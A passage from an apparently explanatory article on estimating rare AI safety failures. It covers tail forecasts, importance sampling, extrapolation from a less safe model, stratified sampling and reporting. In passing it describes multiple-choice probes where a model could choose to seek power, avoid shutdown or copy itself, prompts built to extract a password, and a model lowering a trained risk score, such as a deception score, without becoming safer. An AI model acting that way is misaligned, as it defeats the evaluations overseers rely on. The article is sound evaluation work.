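In a second experiment, without attackers, Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by an average of 5 percentage points with the line and 12 with the log-normal fit. The line's advantage was smaller when no system prompt in the test set had raised the probability above 50%, which is when a forecast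 matters most. The errors in those cases were 14 and 18 points.

### What counted as harm

Measuring a probability of one in a million by sampling takes millions of answers per query, so Jones and colleagues mostly used substitutes. For worst-query and aggregate risk, they calculated the model's probability of replying with one fixed sentence containing the dangerous fact. This takes a single pass through the model but ignores every other wording of the fact. For behavior frequency, they calculated the probability of the key word given the start of that sentence, which is relevant only if an attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer.

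They also ran a smaller test with real answers, sampling 100 to 500 per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counting those that contained the key word. The forecasts for worst-query risk were off by an average factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 for reusing the highest probability in the test set. When the highest probability rose from below 50% in the test set to above 50% in deployment, the forecast was also above 50% three-quarters of the time. These errors are much smaller than in the larger test, but the outputs being forecast were also much more common. Five hundred answers can't measure an elicitation probability far below one in 500. The key word is still an imperfect sign of harm, since a safety warning can contain the same word as a recipe.

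Angell and colleagues criticize relying on a fixed sentence and instead use importance sampling to estimate the chance of any harmful answer. They tested their forecasts on 7,725 reworded harmful requests, using 30% to predict the worst case among the other 70%. They calculated the chance that at least one new request would exceed a given level of risk from the share of tested requests that exceeded it.

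The predictions matched the outcomes well, but the test was easy in two ways. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set, so the predictions required little extrapolation. The requests also came in groups of 25 rewordings, and a random split puts versions of nearly every request in both sets. Predicting the risk of entirely new requests would be harder.

### The same kind of inputs, only more of them

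All these forecasts assume that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues met this assumption by drawing both sets from the same machine-written queries. Their results therefore show how well 1,000 such queries predict the next 90,000, but not how well they predict 90,000 queries from real users. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could build test sets from past traffic or a small beta release. Developers could also repeat the forecast during deployment, using newer inputs, to get some warning before the risk became too high.

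The experiments also extrapolated over a much smaller range than a real service would require. The deployment sets were at most 900 times as large as the test sets, while one day of ChatGPT's traffic is about 2.5 million times as large as a test set of 1,000 inputs. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to larger deployments, but they had no practical way to check.

An evaluator can still check part of the line. With 10,000 scored inputs, they can fit the line to a random 1,000 and see whether it predicts the highest scores among the other 9,000. This would reveal a tail that bends within that range, but not a group of inputs too rare to appear among the 10,000.

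### Why the line can be too high or too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates the forecast error by cause. One part affects every model and usually makes the forecast too high. The method assumes that about one input in 1,000 would score above the highest of 1,000 observed scores. The true fraction varies by chance and averages about one in 1,800 on a logarithmic scale, so the fitted line tends to climb too fast.

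This bias grows as the forecast extrapolates further. With a tail like the one in the worked example and a deployment set 100 times as large as the test set, the forecast would typically be about 3% when the true highest probability is 1%. The bias may explain why Jones and colleagues found more overestimates than underestimates. A different rule for assigning survival probabilities to the ten scores can remove the average bias but not the random error.

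The tail may also bend beyond the tested range. The forecast will be too high if the scores rise more slowly than the line, and too low if they rise faster. Schwarzer and Niekum found that the tails of several scores differed greatly on real prompts from WildChat. When they used 5,000 prompts to forecast the maximum among 50,000, the line was too high for both the length and the toxicity of a small model's answers. Both scores seem to have a ceiling, so they level off while the line keeps rising.

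The most dangerous error comes from a rare, high-risk group of inputs that is missing from the test set. Suppose one input in 10,000 contains a type of attack that works half the time. A test set of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of containing no such attack, while a deployment of 100,000 contains about ten. In the worked example, the forecast for the highest elicitation probability would still be 1.7%, but the true value would be 50%. The model would fail about five times, whereas the line predicts an average of 0.13. Fitting a better curve to the 1,000 scores would not fix this if the model's behavior on common inputs carries no information about its behavior on the rare ones.

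Forecasts can also be too low on natural prompts, either for this reason or because the tail bends. Schwarzer and Niekum took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The extrapolated line underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, the highest probability in a deployment set of 2,050 prompts was about 60 times the forecast, though that set was only eight times as large as the test set.

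These results make Jones and colleagues' figure of 34% underestimates less reassuring. Machine-written queries from a single instruction are probably more uniform than real prompts, with fewer small groups that behave differently. A developer who applies the method to user traffic shouldn't assume that its errors will usually be overestimates.

### Training a model to fail predictably

The shape of the tail depends partly on the model, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast more accurate. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set. They fit the line to the highest test scores, measure its error on the highest deployment scores, and adjust the model to reduce that error. Another term in the training objective discourages changes to the model's ordinary behavior.

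Without another safeguard, the model could become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of the failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks any adjustment that would improve the forecast by raising an input's risk score.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested this version in two artificial settings. In a password game, a small language model had instructions never to reveal a password and received prompts meant to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts contained optimized attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually had none and a deployment set of 891 usually had at least one. In the other setting, an agent had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding traps. About 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps, and the test sets usually included none of these.

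| Method | Password game | Grid with traps |
|---|---|---|
| Training for an accurate forecast | about 60 | 14 |
| Training directly for safety or performance | under 6 | 15 |
| Correcting the forecast without changing the model | under 6 | 6 |

*Factor by which each method reduced the squared forecast error on new sets of inputs, from Schwarzer and Niekum.*

In the password game, the new method clearly gave better forecasts. But it also lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, as did training the model directly not to leak, and the accuracy of the forecast hardly matters at such tiny probabilities. In the grid, training for the forecast was no better than ordinary training until the researchers also applied a statistical correction to both forecasts, which raised the factors to 52 and 26.

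A gentler version of the method, designed to change the model as little as possible, is a better test of whether predictability is useful in itself. It reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on toxic WildChat prompts, where the typical error therefore shrank by a factor of about 1.8. The forecast improved for 33 of the 40 WildChat sets kept out of training.

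Training on a risk score may make it a worse measure of risk. In the password game, the score is the probability that the first token of the answer is the password, so a model could lower it by writing a few harmless words before the password. Schwarzer and Niekum raise this problem and looked for it by sampling 8,064 longer answers from larger models. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, 170 of which had the leak after the first token. The trained model never leaked it. By the rule of three, its leak rate on those prompts could still be as high as one in 2,700, but the absence of leaks is good evidence that training had not merely moved them later in the answer.

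The researchers recommend checking trained models with measurements that were not used in training. This is harder for a behavior like deception, because nobody has a complete list of the ways a model could lower its deception score without becoming more honest. The method also needs examples of the rare inputs during training, and the researchers tested it only on new inputs of the same kinds. It may therefore bring a known type of attack closer to the line, but there is no evidence that it does so for types nobody has collected.

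### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Another method keeps the input fixed and extrapolates across models. Developers often have versions of a model with less safety training, in which harmful answers are common. Pernice and Aranguri blend such a version with the target model, measure how often the blends fail, and extend the trend to the target model. They call the method Logit Path Extrapolation. Logits are the scores a model gives to each possible next token before converting them into probabilities.

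Their target was Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, and the less safe version was the same model with its refusal direction removed. At every token, they combined the two models' logits:

blended logits = α × target + (1 − α) × less safe version

The answers come from the less safe version when α is 0 and from the target when α is 1. Pernice and Aranguri observed that once a blend complies with fewer than about 50% of harmful requests, the logarithm of its compliance rate falls roughly linearly as α increases.

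The procedure starts near the target model, at α = 0.95, and lowers α in steps of 0.05, sampling ten answers at each step, until at least half of them comply. It then raises α back toward the target, sampling up to 100 answers per step, and stops when none comply. Finally, it fits a line to the logarithms of the measured compliance rates.

Suppose the compliance rate is 10% at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.6. If it keeps falling tenfold with each step of 0.1, it will be one in a million at α = 1. But a sample of 100 answers at α = 0.6 would contain only one compliant answer on average, and could easily contain two. The measured rate would then be 2%, and the same extrapolation would give about 32 in a million. Using more points reduces this sensitivity, but small errors in the slope still have large effects on the estimate at α = 1.

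Pernice and Aranguri tested Logit Path Extrapolation on harmful requests from HarmBench that the target model had never complied with in 100 attempts. They divided these requests into those with at least one compliant answer in 100,000 attempts and those with none, then measured how reliably each method ranked requests in the first group above those in the second. Logit Path Extrapolation matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers and beat importance sampling.

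The 30-fold saving therefore applies to sorting requests, which is easier than measuring their rates. The comparison with importance sampling may also be somewhat unfair, because Pernice and Aranguri used the less safe model as the proposal without adjusting it, whereas Angell and colleagues tuned their proposal to keep it close to the target.

The method depends on the straight line, which Pernice and Aranguri describe as an empirical pattern that may not hold in other settings. Importance sampling does not need this assumption, but its weights become unstable for long answers. The blended models only have to produce answers that a grader can label as passes or failures, so Pernice and Aranguri suggest that the method could also work for whole conversations or automated attacks with many steps.

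An evaluator could also use the blended models to estimate the elicitation probability of each of 1,000 inputs, then fit Jones and colleagues' line to the ten highest. The forecast would take less compute, but it would base one extrapolation on another. The evaluator would also need to remeasure those ten inputs with fresh samples before extending the line, as with the best prompt from a search.

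## Combining the strategies into one estimate and reporting it

Random sampling, filtering, synthetic inputs and adversarial search can give very different figures for the same model. An invented example can show how different, because we can calculate its true rate. Suppose a month's traffic consists of ten million conversations with one answer each, and Model E has a different elicitation probability in each of three groups.

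| Group | Conversations | Elicitation probability | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,990,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 |
| Sensitive | 9,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9 |
| Attacks | 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 50 |

*An invented month of traffic for Model E.*

The total is 60 failures, or 0.6 per 100,000 conversations. Assume for now that the grader makes no mistakes.

A random sample of 100,000 conversations contains 0.6 failures on average, so it has a 55% chance of containing none. A filter might flag 10,000 conversations, including 90% of the attacks and 40% of the sensitive conversations. The failure rate among the flagged conversations is 0.49%, about 800 times the true rate. On a synthetic set with equal numbers of sensitive and attack inputs, the model fails 2.55% of the time. If a tester tries each attack input 100 times, 99.4% of the inputs succeed at least once.

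### A safer-looking model that fails more often

Model F fails on 1% of sensitive conversations and 1% of attacks, and is otherwise identical to Model E. It will fail about 101 times a month, 68% more often than Model E.

| Measure | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| True rate per 100,000 | 0.60 | 1.01 |
| Chance of no failures in 100,000 random conversations | 55% | 36% |
| Failure rate among flagged conversations | 0.49% | 0.45% |
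| Failure rate on the synthetic set | 2.55% | 1.0% |
| Attack inputs that succeed within 100 tries | 99.4% | 63% |

*Results of each strategy for the two models.*

Filtering, synthetic inputs and adversarial search all make Model F look safer. They give too much weight to attacks, which Model F resists better, and too little to sensitive conversations, which are nine times as common as attacks in the traffic. Random sampling favors the safer model on average, but samples of 100,000 per model rank the two correctly only 45% of the time. The models tie 34% of the time, and the less safe one looks safer 21% of the time.

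Reversals like this also happen with real models. Williams and colleagues reported that the rate of disallowed sexual content in real traffic rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Over the same period, the failure rate on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts benchmark fell from 6.6% to 3.9%. Deployment simulation also predicted a fall, so using real conversations doesn't rule out such errors.

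The choice of tests matters most for models of similar quality. *aiXamine* (2026) scored models on nine kinds of test and weighted the scores differently for six settings, such as healthcare and coding. Among the 15 best models, 27% of the pairs changed order when the weights changed. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models by how often they gave unsafe answers, and found that the middle-ranked models changed rank most across benchmarks and scoring methods.

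### Weighting each group by its share of traffic

Weighting the three elicitation probabilities by traffic share recovers the true rate:

0.999 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.0009 × 10⁻³ + 0.0001 × 0.05 = 6.0 × 10⁻⁶

The synthetic test can supply the last two elicitation probabilities if its inputs are realistic and the evaluator doesn't average the two results to get 2.55%.

Attacks cause 83% of Model E's failures, so the estimate depends heavily on their share of traffic. If attacks double to 2,000 a month, Model E fails 110 times instead of 60, while Model F fails 111 times. Above 2,025 attacks a month, Model E fails more often than Model F. If developers publish the failure rate for each group, readers can recalculate the total for a different mix of traffic.

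The shares are also estimates. A random sample of 100,000 conversations contains about ten attacks, so the estimate of their share has a relative standard error of 32%, which adds an error of about 26% to Model E's overall rate. Still, the share is easier to measure than the failure rate, because attacks are 17 times as common as failures.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar correction for existing benchmarks, multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by how common that category is in WildChat. The result is rough, because benchmark prompts may be harder than real messages on the same subject.

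Their example also shows why evaluators should publish both the failure rate and the prevalence. For violence and extremism, Claude 3 Haiku's failure rate of 19.4% and the listed prevalence of 0.79% give about 150 cases per 100,000, but the published result is 1,150. For sexual content, the listed figures give about 900, but the published result is 120. The published results match the listed figures if the two prevalences are swapped. The discrepancy changes which category looks worse, and readers can notice it only because the table lists both factors.

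### Dividing the labels among the groups

Suppose the evaluator can afford n labels in total and gives nₕ of them to group h. Let Wₕ be the group's share of traffic, eₕ its elicitation probability, and σₕ = √(eₕ(1 − eₕ)) the standard deviation of a single result. The variance of the combined estimate is

V = Σ Wₕ² σₕ² / nₕ

One more label in group h lowers V by about Wₕ²σₕ²/nₕ². If this reduction were larger in one group than in another, moving a label to that group would improve the estimate. At the best division, the reduction is therefore the same everywhere, which means that

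**nₕ is proportional to Wₕ × σₕ**

This rule is called Neyman allocation, and *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces it to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. If a label costs cₕ in group h, the same argument makes the allocation proportional to Wₕσₕ/√cₕ.

| Group | Wₕ × σₕ | Labels out of 100,000 | Failures found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.000316 | 86,279 | 0.009 |
| Sensitive | 0.000028 | 7,769 | 8 |
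| Attacks | 0.000022 | 5,952 | 298 |

*Neyman allocation for Model E. With only 1,000 attack conversations, the evaluator samples about six answers to each.*

About 86% of the labels go to the ordinary conversations, although these account for less than 2% of the failures. Because the group is so large, each failure found there would represent 116 in the traffic, and chance therefore has a large effect on the estimated total. This allocation gives a relative standard error of 19%, compared with 129% for 100,000 random conversations. Random sampling would need about 4.5 million labels for the same precision.

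In this population, the evaluator would get a more accurate estimate by ignoring ordinary conversations. Using all 100,000 labels on the other two groups gives an estimate that is 1.7% too low on average, with a relative standard error of only 2.7%. But this works only because ordinary conversations fail just once in ten million. If they failed once in 100,000, the true rate would be 1.6 per 100,000, and the evaluator would still report 0.59 per 100,000. Labeling ordinary conversations mainly guards against being wrong about this group, which is the largest. With 86,279 labels on it, the evaluator would have a 58% chance of seeing at least one failure if the group's failure rate were one in 100,000.

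The 45-fold saving over random sampling also depends on the evaluator being able to sort every conversation into the right group. The filter described above only separates flagged from unflagged conversations, and the unflagged ones still contain 100 attacks and 5,400 sensitive conversations. The best allocation then gives 94% of the labels to the unflagged conversations, and the relative standard error is 60%. This reduces the saving over random sampling to less than fivefold.

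Neyman allocation also requires the elicitation probabilities, which the evaluator is trying to measure. A pilot sample can provide rough values, and adaptive methods can update them as labels come in. At each step, *TS-Neyman* draws a plausible value for each group's variance and chooses which group to label from next as if those values were true. Groups with few labels have a wide range of plausible values, so the method keeps sampling from them.

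*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the standard deviations from how consistently a smaller model answers the questions. It adds 0.75 to each estimate so that groups that look easy still get labels. On benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the method saved an average of 22.9% of the labels. The constant would be far too large for rare failures, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no result never exceeds 0.5. In the invented population, adding it would send 99.9% of the labels to ordinary conversations, which is almost the same as sampling at random.

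### When the largest group shows no failures

Suppose the evaluator grades all 10,000 flagged conversations and a random 90,000 of the others. A typical result is 49 failures among the flagged conversations and none among the others, which happens 90% of the time. The estimate is 0.49 per 100,000. The 49 failures alone give a 95% interval of 0.36 to 0.65, but that interval would be misleading for the overall rate because it ignores failures the filter missed.

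The evaluator can get an overall upper bound by calculating a 97.5% bound for each group and adding the two. The bound is 4.1 failures per 100,000 for the unflagged group, where the sample contained no failures, and 0.65 for the flagged group, so the overall rate is at most about 4.7 per 100,000 with 95% confidence. This bound is eight times the true rate, and almost all of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged conversations.

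Facebook had policies that only one post in 10,000 to 100,000 violated. Its reviewers labeled about 1,000 items a day for each policy and sometimes found no violations. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2020) explain that for such policies, the company gave regulators an upper bound on the violation rate instead of a best estimate. They also warn against the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the labeled data. If the data contain no violations, neither will the resamples, so the bootstrap gives an upper bound of zero.

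Their own method divides posts into groups by classifier score and adds a fraction of an imaginary violation to each group, which is half a violation each when there are two groups. This is reasonable for an upper bound but can badly distort a best estimate. In the example, half a failure among the 90,000 unflagged labels would represent 55 failures in the traffic, raising the estimate from 0.49 to about 1.05 per 100,000.

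Williams and colleagues added the same half a case to their counts so they could calculate ratios for categories with no cases. In a single random sample of 200,000, this raises the estimated rate by only 0.25 per 100,000. An evaluator who combines groups of very different sizes should leave the best estimate unadjusted and state the upper bound separately.

### Which strategy to use

The choice depends on how rare the behavior is, whether the input or the answer is rare, and what the evaluator can access.

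| Situation | Main strategy | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Access to traffic, rate above about 1 in 20,000 | Deployment simulation on random conversations | Overall rate |
| Access to traffic, lower rate, rare inputs | Filter plus a weighted sample of all other conversations | Overall rate, with a looser upper bound |
| Ordinary inputs, very rare bad answers, access to token probabilities | Importance sampling or splitting on real inputs | Elicitation probability of those inputs |
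| No access to traffic, ordinary chat | New answers to public conversations, such as WildChat | Rough rate and comparisons between models |
| New use with no logs | Synthetic inputs | Failure rate in each situation |
| Deliberate misuse | Adversarial search with a fixed budget | Chance that a specified attacker succeeds |

*Choice of strategy by rarity and access.*

The limit of 1 in 20,000 assumes a sample of 200,000 conversations, which would contain ten failures at that rate. OpenAI recommends targeted evaluations for severe behaviors that are too rare for its simulations. It notes that these evaluations take much more manual work than a simulation, which reuses conversations and graders once it is set up.

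To plan the sample size, Dobi and colleagues suggest first deciding how small a change the measurement must detect. This determines the acceptable half-width h of the 95% interval. For a rate θ, the required number of random conversations is about

n = 1.96² × θ / h²

Measuring Model E's rate to within 50% takes about 2.6 million random conversations. It would take about 57,000 labels with perfectly sorted groups and about 550,000 with the filter. Before settling on its sampling settings, Pinterest tests them for a few days and checks how many violations turn up and how wide the intervals are.

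The strategies work best in sequence:

1. Define the behavior, the unit and the reference distribution, and decide what rate would be unacceptable.
2. Use adversarial search, synthetic inputs and user reports to find different kinds of failure.
3. Build the filter and the grading instructions from these failures, then freeze both.
4. Apply the filter to a new batch of traffic and grade a random sample from every group, including the one that looks safest.
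5. Sample many answers to each input, or use importance sampling or splitting, where ordinary inputs only rarely lead to a bad answer.
6. Weight the results by traffic share and calculate an upper bound that covers the groups without failures.

After release, the evaluator can repeat the measurement on the new model's own traffic.

### Keeping discovery separate from measurement

Failures found in step 2 must not count toward the rate in step 6. Adding one failure found by searching to a random sample of 100,000 conversations raises the estimate by 1 per 100,000, which is more than Model E's true rate. The evaluator can reuse definitions, filters and group boundaries from discovery when measuring the rate, because they affect where the evaluator looks but don't add cases to the count.

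If users report failures from the traffic being measured, the evaluator can put all reported conversations in a separate group, grade every one, and exclude them from the sample of the remaining traffic, so that each reported conversation counts exactly once.

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, says that tuning a test on the same data used for the final result is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends three non-overlapping sets: two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation.

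Those proportions don't suit rare failures. If the month's 60 failures were split this way, only 12 to 18 would be left for the final measurement. NAAIMES describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. An evaluator of rare failures should normally reverse the proportions and keep most of the traffic for measurement. Splitting by user and date is safer than splitting individual messages at random, which can put near-copies of one conversation in both sets.

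### What to report

For the example with 49 failures, a complete result might look like this.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Behavior and unit | Dangerous medical advice, counted once per answer |
| Reference distribution | Ten million text conversations from October, excluding business accounts and file uploads |
| Numerators and denominators | 49 failures in all 10,000 flagged conversations; none in 90,000 of the other 9,990,000 |
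| Best estimate | 0.49 per 100,000, likely to be low because the filter misses some cases |
| Uncertainty | At most 4.7 per 100,000 with 95% confidence |
| Grader error | People confirmed all 49 failures; the grader caught 196 of 200 known failures in a separate test |
| Separation of data | Filter and grading instructions fixed on September traffic |
| Untested regions | Voice, file uploads, later turns, and attacks that did not occur in October |

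*A sample report. The upper bound covers sampling error but not grading error.*

Published benchmarks often leave out much of this. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 relied mainly or entirely on pass–fail proportions, typically without confidence intervals, and only 72 specified which risks they covered. Yu and colleagues recommend calling such a proportion an "observed frequency" rather than a "probability", since readers may take a probability to apply outside the test.

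For adversarial tests, the evaluator should also state the number of attempts per goal and whether one success is enough.

A report that gives results for subgroups should include the number of failures in each one. Dobi and colleagues use one daily sample to calculate separate rates by country, part of the site and age of the content. With only 49 failures, a breakdown into ten countries would leave an average of about five per country, too few to tell most of the countries' rates apart. When a rate suddenly changes, Pinterest relabels the same items and has experts check the violations that most affect the estimate before it accepts the change as real.

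### Comparison with official guidance

Recent government guidance supports most of these steps but contains little about rare failures. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. It also says that such tests can't meet every evaluation objective.

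A second document, AI 800-3, covers the statistics. NIST's February 2026 summary, *New Report*, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second, because estimates of the second also include uncertainty about which questions ended up in the benchmark. NIST asks evaluators to state which accuracy they are estimating and their assumptions.

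Evaluations of rare failures need a third quantity besides the two NIST defines, the failure rate in actual traffic. Model E's failure rate on the synthetic set is 2.55% under either NIST definition, if the wider population has the same even mix of sensitive and attack inputs. Its failure rate in traffic is about 4,000 times lower.

AI 800-3 also recommends generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression that can separate differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. This matches the distinction between rare inputs and rare bad answers. NIST demonstrated the method on 22 AI models and three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, where wrong answers are common. The method requires an assumption about how difficulty varies between questions. For failures at one in a million, the result would depend mostly on the assumed shape of the distribution's tail,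 as with the log-normal forecasts that Jones and colleagues tested.

Like the procedure above, NAAIMES recommends defining the target in advance, reporting uncertainty, keeping full logs and preregistering the analysis. It also recommends drafting the report of results before testing the model. But it excludes evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, as well as red teaming, building new evaluations and interpreting results, so it doesn't cover most of the work of measuring a rare failure.

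NAAIMES recommends checking an automated grader against human judgments on a representative sample. A representative sample of 1,000 conversations with Model E has only a 0.6% chance of containing a failure, so evaluators can use it to find false alarms but almost never missed cases. They also need known failures from filtering and searches to test the grader's recall, and should report the two results separately.
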